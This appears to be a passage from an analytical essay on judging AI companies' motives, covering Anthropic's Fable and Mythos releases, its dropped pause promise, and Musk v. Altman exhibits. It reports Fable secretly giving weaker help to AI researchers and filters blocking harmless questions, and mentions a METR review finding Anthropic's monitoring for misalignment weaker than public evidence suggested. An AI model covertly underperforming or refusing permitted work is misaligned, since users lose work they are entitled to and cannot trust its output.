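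AI researchers protested within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs" (Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, proposed a test of Anthropic's sincerity. If it wanted to slow down AI that improves itself, the company with the best model should stop using it for its own AI research and let everyone else use it, but Anthropic was doing the reverse (Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

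Howard's objection works against part of the stated reason, because a company that worries about the overall pace of AI should worry about its own contribution, especially if it is in the lead. The objection works less well against the rest, because Anthropic was most concerned about developers with weaker safeguards than its own. Its leaders would exempt themselves if they sincerely believed that they were the careful ones, but also if they wanted to hold back their competitors, so the exemption does little to distinguish the two motives.

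### The apology and Thompson's reading

Anthropic reversed the secret part of the policy almost at once. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that Fable would openly pass such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the limits. According to that statement, visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and building robust ones takes time. The company said that hiding the safeguards allowed it to aim them more narrowly and launch Fable sooner.

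In the system card, Anthropic had explained why it was limiting the model, but not why it was doing so secretly. Part of the reason turned out to be speed. The company was admitting that it had put its wish to launch quickly ahead of its users' interest in knowing what they were getting. The admission is believable because it reflects badly on the company, although haste is also a less damaging explanation than some of the alternatives.

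The limits themselves stayed in place, according to *Anthropic reverses course on hidden AI restrictions following developer backlash*. Anthropic evidently thought it could defend refusing to help its rivals, but not misleading them about the refusal. The need to defend its actions is the kind of constraint Skinner described, and it worked here regardless of why Anthropic had wanted the limits.

Thompson did not blame Anthropic for not wanting to help its competitors, but he thought the episode showed that the company believes nobody else should be building frontier models at all. He thought its safety arguments are effective because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications", and its leaders really believe that they alone take the danger seriously. He called it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that the policies that follow from this belief are also great for business.

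Anthropic's simpler explanation is that more capable models are more dangerous, so the company needs more data to catch attackers and has to be careful whom it helps. In both this account and Thompson's, the company means what it says. The accounts differ on how far Anthropic's interests have shaped its beliefs. Its announcements are little help in judging this, since sincere people would write the same words whether or not their interests had shaped what they believed.

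Thompson did overstate how well the policies suit the business. Customers were upset that Anthropic kept data for 30 days and that Fable blocked harmless questions. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". A company that cared only about sales would have had some reason to avoid both practices. The strength of that reason depends on how much business Anthropic lost, and it has not published a figure.

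### The promise to pause

Four months before the Fable launch, Anthropic had used the danger of a race to justify dropping a safety promise. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer included the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

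Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons in a post published the same day. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models. As an example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that judged the highest standard of protection against theft to be "currently not possible".

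Anthropic treated the race as a reason to keep going in February and as a reason to hold others back in June. These positions are consistent if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, because the world is then safer when Anthropic stays ahead. But a company that starts from this premise can justify almost anything that keeps it ahead, so the consistency should not count for much in Anthropic's favor.

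Anthropic acknowledged in the post that it could have kept its old promise in name by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It could easily have left this admission out. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy and openly dropped the inconvenient commitment, which is more honest than reinterpreting it but leaves less of it in place.

A more awkward passage concerns the public safety goals introduced in the new policy. Anthropic wrote that it would try not to weaken them "simply because we are unable to achieve them", but the same document abandoned an earlier commitment partly because the company might be unable to meet it. The word "simply" makes the promise consistent with that decision, since Anthropic also had other reasons, but it would also let the company weaken the new goals if it had other reasons again.

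The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. Mowshowitz thought this was oversimplified but not wrong, and reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its word (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Anthropic's own argument is about competition, so that motive is not hidden. It is less clear what the company's leaders feared losing. They wrote that a responsible developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, but the argument in the policy doesn't mention that it would also lose revenue.

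Anthropic also said that the situation it was worried about had not yet arisen. If so, removing the promise did not lead to the release of any model that the old policy would have stopped. A change in a standing policy can be more useful than the explanation of a single launch because it shows readers what to expect in future. In this case, it showed people who had relied on the old promise that they should no longer do so.

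### How far the comparison with war manifestos goes

Like the rulers Repgen studied, AI companies use a small set of arguments, often combine several and write for more than one audience. Repgen's main warning also applies to them. None of these texts can establish what a company would have done without its stated reason, which of its executives held that reason, or whether the company left out a more important one. When a text reveals a second motive, as the GPT-4 report did, it usually doesn't show how much that motive mattered.

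The comparison is weaker in other ways. Rulers wrote for readers who broadly agreed on what made a war just, but no such doctrine exists for releasing an AI model. Companies disagree even about whether openness is a danger or a protection, and OpenAI could openly cite competition as a reason. This makes frank statements easier but silence harder to interpret. Everyone knew why a ruler didn't mention his greed, but an AI company may leave out its costs because they are embarrassing, because it wants to keep them from competitors, or because they didn't affect the decision.

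Counting stated reasons also works less well here. Hathaway and colleagues could compare hundreds of manifestos from many countries, but only a few companies make frontier models, and the same few people probably shape many of their explanations. A table of how often companies cite misuse or a race would largely reflect the habits of two or three communications departments. But the amount of labour, which led Repgen to set motives aside, is hardly a problem here. A handful of researchers could study every important release decision since 2019 in detail.

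They could also question the people involved, whereas historians can't ask Charles V what he meant by "pretext". Vincent reached Sutskever within about a day of GPT-4's announcement and got him to rank two reasons that the report had only listed. Living witnesses have careers and shares to protect, and they may repeat the official version until they believe it. But a good interviewer can ask follow-up questions, and a witness who has left the company may later give a different answer.

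Internal records are also more plentiful than they were for Repgen. AI companies make many of their decisions in emails and chat messages, which courts can order them to hand over. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has already made some of its founders' early emails public, while most of the people who wrote them still run AI companies.

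## What internal records and insiders have shown

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, claiming that they had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. The trial ran in Oakland, California, from 27 April to 18 May 2026, with more than 20 live witnesses and hundreds of exhibits, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required the lawyers to publish admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. each day, so outsiders could read the founders' emails and text messages, and passages from Brockman's private journal, during the trial.

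The jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed his claims. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), jurors never reached the question of whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its founding mission, so no court has ruled on their motives. Musk's lawyers planned to appeal. But his claims were about donations and corporate structure, so even a verdict on that question might reveal little about why OpenAI released or withheld a model.

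Each side also accused the other of hiding its motives. Musk's lawyers argued that the founders wanted to get rich. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's "real motive" was to help his own AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

### Why OpenAI became less open

An AI developer can be open by publishing its research, sharing its code or letting anyone download its models. OpenAI's founding document promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", as quoted in TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*. The company later cited possible misuse when it withheld GPT-2, and both competition and safety when it kept the details of GPT-4 secret. The exhibits include what OpenAI's founders told each other about openness before either model existed.

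On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk forwarded his co-founders an email from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Hassabis warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous, and he linked to a blog post that argued this at length.

Ilya Sutskever replied within the hour, in an email that the GitHub user sdan (2024) transcribed in full. He explained that the post was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI rapidly becomes far more capable. He argued that if this happened, and if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the technology,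 and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

The safety argument for secrecy dates from January 2016, when OpenAI was a small charity with nothing to sell, so OpenAI can't have invented it later to protect a product. Altman had raised a similar idea before the launch. In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI (2024) published in December 2024, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

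The remark about recruitment casts more doubt on OpenAI's stated reason for its original openness than on its reasons for later secrecy. The founders publicly presented openness as a benefit to humanity, while Sutskever privately valued it for attracting researchers, many of whom want to publish their work. He may have believed in both reasons, and a charity that wants to make AI safe needs good researchers. But readers of the founding document would not have guessed that the policy might end once OpenAI had hired enough people.

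OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a March blog post to show that Musk had agreed to less openness. The quotation in the main text included the safety-minded half of Sutskever's advice but ended just before the remark about recruitment, although the company released the whole email with the post.

### Competitors as a danger

TheWrap offered two readings of OpenAI's later secrecy. The company may have believed it was getting close to the kind of AI Sutskever had in mind, or it may have used that belief as an excuse to keep its research proprietary. The email can't show which is right, because it set out a plan for circumstances that had not yet arisen. In 2023, when OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret, Sutskever told reporters that competition was a more important reason than safety. Someone using safety as an excuse would be more likely to do the opposite, stressing safety in public and competition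 in private.

The table lists what else OpenAI's leaders and their associates wrote about openness. Most of the items come from The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The last is an email that Willison (2026) quoted.

| Date | Writer and recipient | What the writer argued |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Brockman to Musk | Companies may keep AI proprietary, and OpenAI may earn revenue itself one day |
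| January 2018 | Andrej Karpathy to Musk | OpenAI's open research may help Google "for free" |
| October 2020 | Altman to Musk | OpenAI needs billions of dollars to compete with DeepMind, and Microsoft, which had an exclusive licence to the GPT-3 model, is the best source |
| October 2022 | Altman to OpenAI's board | Releasing a small open model would discourage similar releases and make it harder for new rivals to raise money |

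Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote that Google could copy any published advance and apply it with far more computing power. He added that OpenAI might be "making things worse" by helping Google. His argument looks purely commercial, but for OpenAI's founders "worse" could also have meant more dangerous. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence.) People who believe this about a rival will see withholding research from it as both good strategy and a safety measure.

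What jurors heard in 2026 is ambiguous in the same way. According to KTVU's *Live updates* notes on the defence's closing argument, Altman explained that OpenAI had removed the open-source promise from its founding certificate to avoid speeding up its competitors. The notes date the change to 2022. A company might want slower competitors because it wants their customers or because it thinks they are careless. The notes are also a journalist's summary, which can mislead. KTVU reported that Brockman testified that OpenAI had open-sourced none of its technology while Musk was there, but OpenAI released Gym, an open-source toolkit for training AI agents, in 2016. Either the notes leave something out or Brockman was using "technology" in a narrower sense.

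Altman's 2022 email to the board is the clearest evidence of competitive strategy. He wanted OpenAI to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so before the start-up Stability or somebody else did. One of his reasons was that this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The passage doesn't mention danger, though someone afraid of a reckless race might also want fewer entrants. The email suggests that OpenAI's chief executive was willing to release a weak model openly to hold back rivals, much as the company used secrecy about its stronger models.

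The email was only a proposal. OpenAI did not release another downloadable language model until August 2025, almost three years later, when it had new competitors and much stronger models. Someone who read only the email might have concluded that the release was imminent.

The records indicate that both safety and strategy motivated OpenAI's secrecy. The safety argument is too old to be an excuse made up afterwards, but the commercial argument also appears too often to dismiss as an afterthought. OpenAI had a financial reason for secrecy too, because it needed billions of dollars from Microsoft, which wanted something exclusive in return. The documents don't show what OpenAI would have published if its leaders had worried only about misuse or only about competition from Google.

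### What Brockman wrote to himself

By 2017, the founders had realised that OpenAI needed far more money than donors were likely to give. They discussed creating a "B-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. Musk wanted to control it, and the others refused. Brockman recorded his thoughts about these negotiations in his journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained for the lawsuit.

Brockman's journal looks like ideal evidence of motive, because a journal's author has no audience to win over. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters during the trial that it contained Brockman's "own unfiltered words". Its most quoted line, from August 2017, is "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By the time of the trial, his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

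This short line exists in different versions. In KTVU's notes, Brockman writes that the plan "would take me to 1-billion dollars", while in Bloomberg's version he asks himself what would make him a billionaire. Several outlets print the question, which is probably correct. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's president Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* also gives the question, but dates the entry to August 2018, six months after Musk had left the board. The date is probably wrong, since Brockman wrote in the same passage that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon".

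Musk's lawyer Steven Molo used the line to argue that Brockman cared more about becoming a billionaire than about humanity. Brockman said the entry was about a "fork in the road", where the founders could either give Musk total control or raise money without him. He also testified that his financial interests come second to OpenAI's mission, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. This was an easy claim to make, and with $30 billion at stake he had strong reason to make it whether or not it was true.

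The entry is strong evidence that Brockman thought about getting rich, and he may well have preferred a for-profit company to a charity partly for that reason. But a desire for wealth explains much less about whether to reject Musk, the choice he was writing about, because Brockman could have become a billionaire under Musk too if the company had succeeded. Under a division of shares that he and Sutskever proposed the following month, Musk would have held 51.2% of the new company, and Brockman, Altman and Sutskever about 11% each.

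In another email that September, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they would happily give up their equity and personal control to work with him. This seems to contradict the journal, but they were negotiating and trying to win Musk over. The offer would be better evidence of their priorities if Musk had accepted it and they had kept their word.

### The entry about a lie

In January 2026 the judge allowed the case to go to trial, citing a note that Brockman wrote in his journal in November 2017. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis had told Musk that September that Brockman wanted to continue with the non-profit. In the November note, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the non-profit, and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Toberoff said the ruling confirmed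 substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances".

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of the entry and gave a different reading, in which Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the non-profit on his terms, and Brockman was reminding himself not to make a promise he might break. The two men never accepted the terms. OpenAI's reading fits the words better than Toberoff's, because people planning to lie don't usually warn themselves against it.

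A later line is harder for OpenAI to explain. In it, Brockman predicted that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Musk's court filing quoted this too, but left out the end of the sentence, which shows Brockman was worried that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit "just without him". The missing words support OpenAI's argument that Musk was not against a for-profit as such, but they also make the plan sound more like a plot. OpenAI answers that nobody lied to Musk and that its founders' preference for a B-corp was no secret. But Brockman could have told no outright lie and still suspected that he was misleading Musk by keeping quiet.

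Brockman also wrote in his private journal that "the true answer is that we want him out", which looks like a confession of motive. But he and the other founders didn't remove Musk from the board. Musk left on his own three months later, after they had spent the winter trying to raise money for the non-profit. OpenAI says they thought it would be wrong to push him out, and it quotes a line from the same entry recording that Sutskever felt this way. They may also have hoped for more of Musk's money.

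A journal often records conflicting thoughts about a difficult decision without showing which one determined the outcome. On the same day, Brockman concluded that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", called it morally bankrupt to convert OpenAI without Musk, and listed three ways forward, with a well-funded non-profit second and quitting to start something new third. Some of the lines are notes on what Musk had said, not Brockman's own opinions. To establish a deciding motive, a reader would have to show that Brockman kept returning to it, that it favoured one option over the others, and that he acted on it when it conflicted with his other aims.

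Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* quotes a broader conclusion from Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance organisation. He asked whether anyone really believed that love of humanity was driving any of this, and answered, "It's power." The founders certainly argued a great deal about control. But one of their stated reasons for denying Musk control was that nobody should control such a technology alone, and that reason deserves the same scrutiny as the billion dollars. It suited people who wanted a share of the control, but they had already stated that reason to Musk in private.

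### The watermark that OpenAI kept back

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had been debating internally for about two years whether to release a watermark it had developed for text written by ChatGPT. The watermark would slightly change how ChatGPT chooses among likely next words or parts of words, leaving a pattern that people can't see but software can detect. According to internal documents described by the newspaper, the method was 99.9% effective when there was enough text. Teachers could have used it to catch students who handed in ChatGPT's work.

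OpenAI publicly gave two main reasons for holding back the tool. Users could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and the tool might stigmatise people who use ChatGPT because English is not their first language. The newspaper reported a further consideration: nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a competitor's product did not.

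Both public reasons have some merit, though the first is weaker than it looks, because a watermark that determined cheats can remove would still catch careless ones. OpenAI's public reasons did not include the risk of losing customers. The survey is in some ways better evidence of a commercial motive than Brockman's journal, because someone at OpenAI thought the risk of losing users over this particular product was important enough to measure. But companies measure many things that don't decide what they do. OpenAI had also commissioned a survey of the wider public, which favoured a detection tool by about four to one, but it still did not release one.

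In October 2024, Google DeepMind researchers described a similar text watermark in *Nature*. They had tested it on nearly 20 million replies from Google's chatbot Gemini and found no noticeable loss of quality. Their method also becomes less reliable when somebody thoroughly rewrites the text. That weakness did not stop Google, although Google may have had less to fear from annoyed students. OpenAI did not follow that year. If OpenAI had mainly feared being the only company with a watermark, Google's decision should have made it somewhat more willing to release one, but users could still have switched to chatbots without a watermark.

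Later conduct may be harder to interpret. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a way that machines can detect. A company that adds a watermark to comply reveals little about why it didn't add one earlier.

### Colleagues who disagree and colleagues who leave

Even people who take part in a decision may not understand each other's motives. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever questioned why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive. "Your stated reasons have changed", they wrote to him, "and it's hard to really understand what's driving it." They had worked with Altman for almost two years and were negotiating with him at the time. They knew that his explanations had changed, which an outsider would not have known, but they still had to guess why.

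Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, speaking personally, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but considered current models low-risk. Hubinger shares much of Coxon's alarm about the future, but his answer leaves open whether Anthropic is acting responsibly.

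By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, 2026). That reply is about procedures, which a company can improve while its staff still feel unable to raise objections.

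Coxon and Robinson gave up jobs at leading companies, so they probably meant what they said. But both were judging how a company behaves in general. To explain why a company delayed a particular model, a witness would need to know who argued for what at the meeting, either from being there or from hearing about it from someone who was. Someone in Robinson's job would have been well placed to notice differences between drafts of a safety report and the published version. An account of one such change that gave its date and named the person who asked for it would be more useful to someone studying motive than the word "broken".

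Judgments of a company's culture also depend on who makes them. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. He and Robinson may both be sincere, since a director mostly sees the decisions that managers bring to the board, while an employee also sees what happens to concerns that never reach it. Witnesses who stay at the company have their own interests too. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, confirmed to Musk's lawyer that his stake in the company was worth more than $50 million. This is a reason to look for other evidence for his testimony, but it doesn't show that any of it was untrue.

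### An outside reviewer with access

Companies can also let outsiders read material they keep from the public. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR saw examples that were missing from the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

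METR's best guess was still that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples made METR find one of the reasons for the conclusion less convincing but did not change the conclusion, so readers of the public version could have agreed with METR about the risk and still trusted the monitoring too much.

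The review tested a claim about risk, not Anthropic's motives. Anthropic could have left out the examples to protect its security, to avoid embarrassment, or both, and METR's finding doesn't distinguish between these. It also doesn't show why Anthropic released any of its models. To find that out, a reviewer would need other documents, such as forecasts of chip supply and revenue, earlier launch dates, and the options that managers put to the chief executive. By admitting METR, Anthropic at least showed that a company can let outsiders check confidential evidence without publishing it. A similar review could in principle examine how a company makes release decisions.

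### Records that lawyers choose and people avoid making

Lawsuits reveal a skewed selection of documents, because lawyers request those that bear on their claims and show the jury those that help their side. During Brockman's testimony, Molo asked a narrow question about texts or emails on removing Musk from the board, then accused Brockman of inventing his explanation for use at the trial. OpenAI's lawyer responded by reading out two lines from the same journal entry, including "real decision is fire Elon". Lopatto (2026), who was reporting on the trial, thought Molo's questioning was misleading. OpenAI has also been selective. It published the 2015 to 2017 emails under the headline "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit", with some passages blacked out. Each side can check the other by supplying the missing lines, but this only works for documents that at least one of them wants to use.

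Most of these documents are about who would own and run OpenAI in its first years. Few are about whether to release a particular model. Rival companies have not had to disclose comparable records. If chip shortages don't come up in the exhibits, for example, that is most likely because nobody in the lawsuit needed to ask about them.

Employees often write more carefully because they know that others may read their words. In July 2018, Zilis told Musk a rumour she had heard from Altman and another friend, that some DeepMind staff were meeting in a London coffee shop without their phones because they didn't trust Hassabis not to read their messages. The story is hearsay about a competitor and may be false. But by 2026, everyone at an AI company could see that Brockman had been made to answer for his private journal in court, and executives who saw this happen to a colleague will probably write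 fewer private notes.

Some decisions leave no record. Brockman and Sutskever decided over breakfast in November 2017 that they truly wanted the B-corp, and outsiders know this only because one of them wrote it down.

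## What conduct shows: two delayed releases tested against rival explanations

Outsiders may wait years to see a company's internal records, but they can see immediately when it releases a model, what it charges and who may use it. These facts can help explain a delay, because a company short of chips has reasons to behave differently from one that fears attackers.

This section compares what each explanation predicts about timing, price, access and safeguards with what happened. Facts that every explanation predicts equally well don't help us choose between them. Ideally, the predictions should be written before the outcome is known, because anyone who already knows it can stretch an explanation to fit. For past decisions, the nearest substitute is a release condition that the company wrote down beforehand.

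For Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, the four main explanations predict roughly the following.

- Danger: Anthropic gives the model to people who can use it to protect important software, and waits for safeguards before selling it to everyone else. The date doesn't depend on the supply of chips.
- Compute: Anthropic keeps the number of users low or the price high until it has more chips or the model becomes cheaper to run. It has little reason to care what customers do with the model.
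- Distillation: Anthropic avoids customers who might train a rival model on the outputs, and resists a general release for as long as it can.
- Publicity: Anthropic announces the danger loudly, then releases the model while people still remember the announcement.

### Mythos Preview from the leak to the general release

In March 2026, a data leak revealed that Anthropic had a new and more powerful model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic had also accidentally published a draft blog post about the model. In the draft, the company described Claude Mythos as very expensive to serve and wrote that it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release" (quoted in The Information, *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*).

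On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and gave a different reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills. In tests, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers could use the same skill. "Largely" leaves room for other reasons, but Anthropic named none in that explanation and didn't mention the cost of running the model.

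Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. The company had therefore chosen to do so and could reverse the decision at any time, so the timing of the reversal may be evidence about its motives.

Anthropic gave some organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for security work. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but promised up to $100 million in free use.

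By the end of April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, and the White House objected. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported security concerns as well. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Five days later, chief executive Dario Amodei told a developer conference that surging demand had caused "difficulties with compute". Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that revenue and usage had been growing 80-fold a year, while the company had planned for tenfold growth.

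The two statements can both be true. The spokesperson was discussing about 70 more companies, while Amodei was explaining why ordinary customers kept running into usage limits. A company can have enough chips to serve 70 security teams but far too few to serve everyone. A chip shortage would then still prevent a general release, so the spokesperson's denial does little to weaken the compute explanation.

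Anthropic was already buying more computing capacity. Its April deal with Google and Broadcom would supply chips only from 2027, but an expanded deal with Amazon would bring some capacity in the first half of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic, SpaceX Deal Boosts Claude Compute and Points to Space-Based AI*. In early May, Anthropic also agreed to take over all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 chips. Regulatory filings described in Chowdhry's *Anthropic* show that SpaceX would increase the supply during May and June.

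On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". A week later, it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale.

Fable has filters, called classifiers, that detect risky requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explains. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the version without some of these safeguards, only to vetted partners. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable now because it was "more confident with our safety guardrails".

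| 2026 | Access and safeguards | Compute and price |
|---|---|---|
| March | | Leaked draft makes general release depend on a more efficient model |
| April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview, for security work only | $25 for input and $125 for output; new deals with Google, Broadcom and Amazon |
| May | Anthropic moves staff to work on safeguards | SpaceX deal; new chips start to arrive |
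| 2 June | About 150 more organisations join | |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general sale with new filters; Mythos 5 stays restricted | $10 for input and $50 for output, for both models |
| 12 June to 1 July | US government order takes both models off the market | |
| 20 July | | Anthropic includes Fable in its larger subscription plans, at half the usage limits |

### Which facts separate the explanations

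In the next table, "yes" means someone who believed the explanation would have expected the fact, "no" means they would have expected something else, and "either" means the fact is little evidence for or against the explanation.

| What happened | Danger | Compute | Distillation | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few organisations got access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Either |
| They could use the model only for security work | Yes | No | Either | Either |
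| Anthropic offered $100 million in free use | Yes | No | Either | Yes |
| The leaked draft tied general release to lower running costs | Either | Yes | Either | Either |
| General release came after nine weeks, at a 60% lower price | Either | Yes | No | Yes |
| The release came with filters that blocked some harmless requests | Yes | Either | Either | No |
| Mythos 5 stayed restricted when Fable 5 went on sale | Yes | No | Either | Either |

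Anthropic's different treatment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is much better evidence of its motives than the small number of users, which most people noticed in April but which is among the least informative facts in the table. The two are the same model and cost the same, so a shortage of chips can't explain why Anthropic sold one to everybody and kept the other for vetted organisations. *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a price of $8 for input and $40 for output, a fifth less than in June, but Anthropic still sells this later version only to vetted security teams and life scientists. Part of its motive may be fear of lawsuits or an angry government if a customer used Mythos in an attack, but it would have no reason to fear these if the model were harmless.

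This is weaker evidence about April, when Anthropic withheld the whole model, not just its hacking skills. Danger explains why nobody outside Project Glasswing got the hacking skills, but it doesn't directly explain why accountants couldn't have a version that refused to hack. The reason was either that the filters were not ready or that Anthropic could not have served that many accountants.

The terms of access are hard to explain by a compute shortage alone. If a shortage of chips had been Anthropic's only reason for limiting access, it could have sold Mythos Preview at $125 per million output tokens to anyone, for any purpose, and let the price limit demand. Instead it gave away up to $100 million of use. That figure is at list price, so it overstates Anthropic's cost, but the chips that partners used for free were unavailable to paying customers.

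In April, Ben Thompson made the fullest case for the compute explanation in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. He argued that Anthropic's problem was less the cost of producing each answer than the loss of other uses for the same chips. Many customers pay a flat subscription, so giving them a model this large would have used up scarce chips without bringing in more money. This is a good explanation of why subscribers didn't get Mythos Preview, but a weaker one of why a bank couldn't pay by the token to use it for ordinary programming.

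Thompson also suggested distillation as a motive. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the answers. Restricting Mythos Preview to known partners would have made this harder, and one of Fable's filters is meant to detect it. But Google and Microsoft, which also build their own models, were among the first to get Mythos Preview, and after nine weeks Anthropic let the public query Fable. Fear of copying probably influenced the design of Fable's safeguards. That fear explains the delay only if the new filter stops most copying, which outsiders can't easily check.

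The publicity explanation is hard to test because it is compatible with nearly everything Anthropic did. Any company that withholds a powerful model and explains why will attract attention, whatever its motive. Some of Anthropic's investors also seem to think the warnings are bad for business. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, they wanted Amodei to tone down his talk of AI doom, though another investor found the company's warnings credible.

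### Safeguards and chips arrived together

Before it released Fable, Anthropic had given two conditions for a general release, efficiency in the leaked draft and safeguards in April. By 9 June it had apparently met both. The 60% price cut suggests that the new model was much cheaper to run, although Anthropic may have accepted a smaller margin. Chips from SpaceX were also arriving at the time. The release date therefore can't show which condition Anthropic had been waiting for.

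The timing of a staffing change is a smaller clue. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of people working on the model's cyber safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. That month began within days of the SpaceX deal. If missing safeguards had been the only obstacle since April, Anthropic would have had good reason to move those people sooner. Perhaps it hurried because it could now serve the public. It may also have needed several weeks of its partners' experience before so many engineers could be useful.

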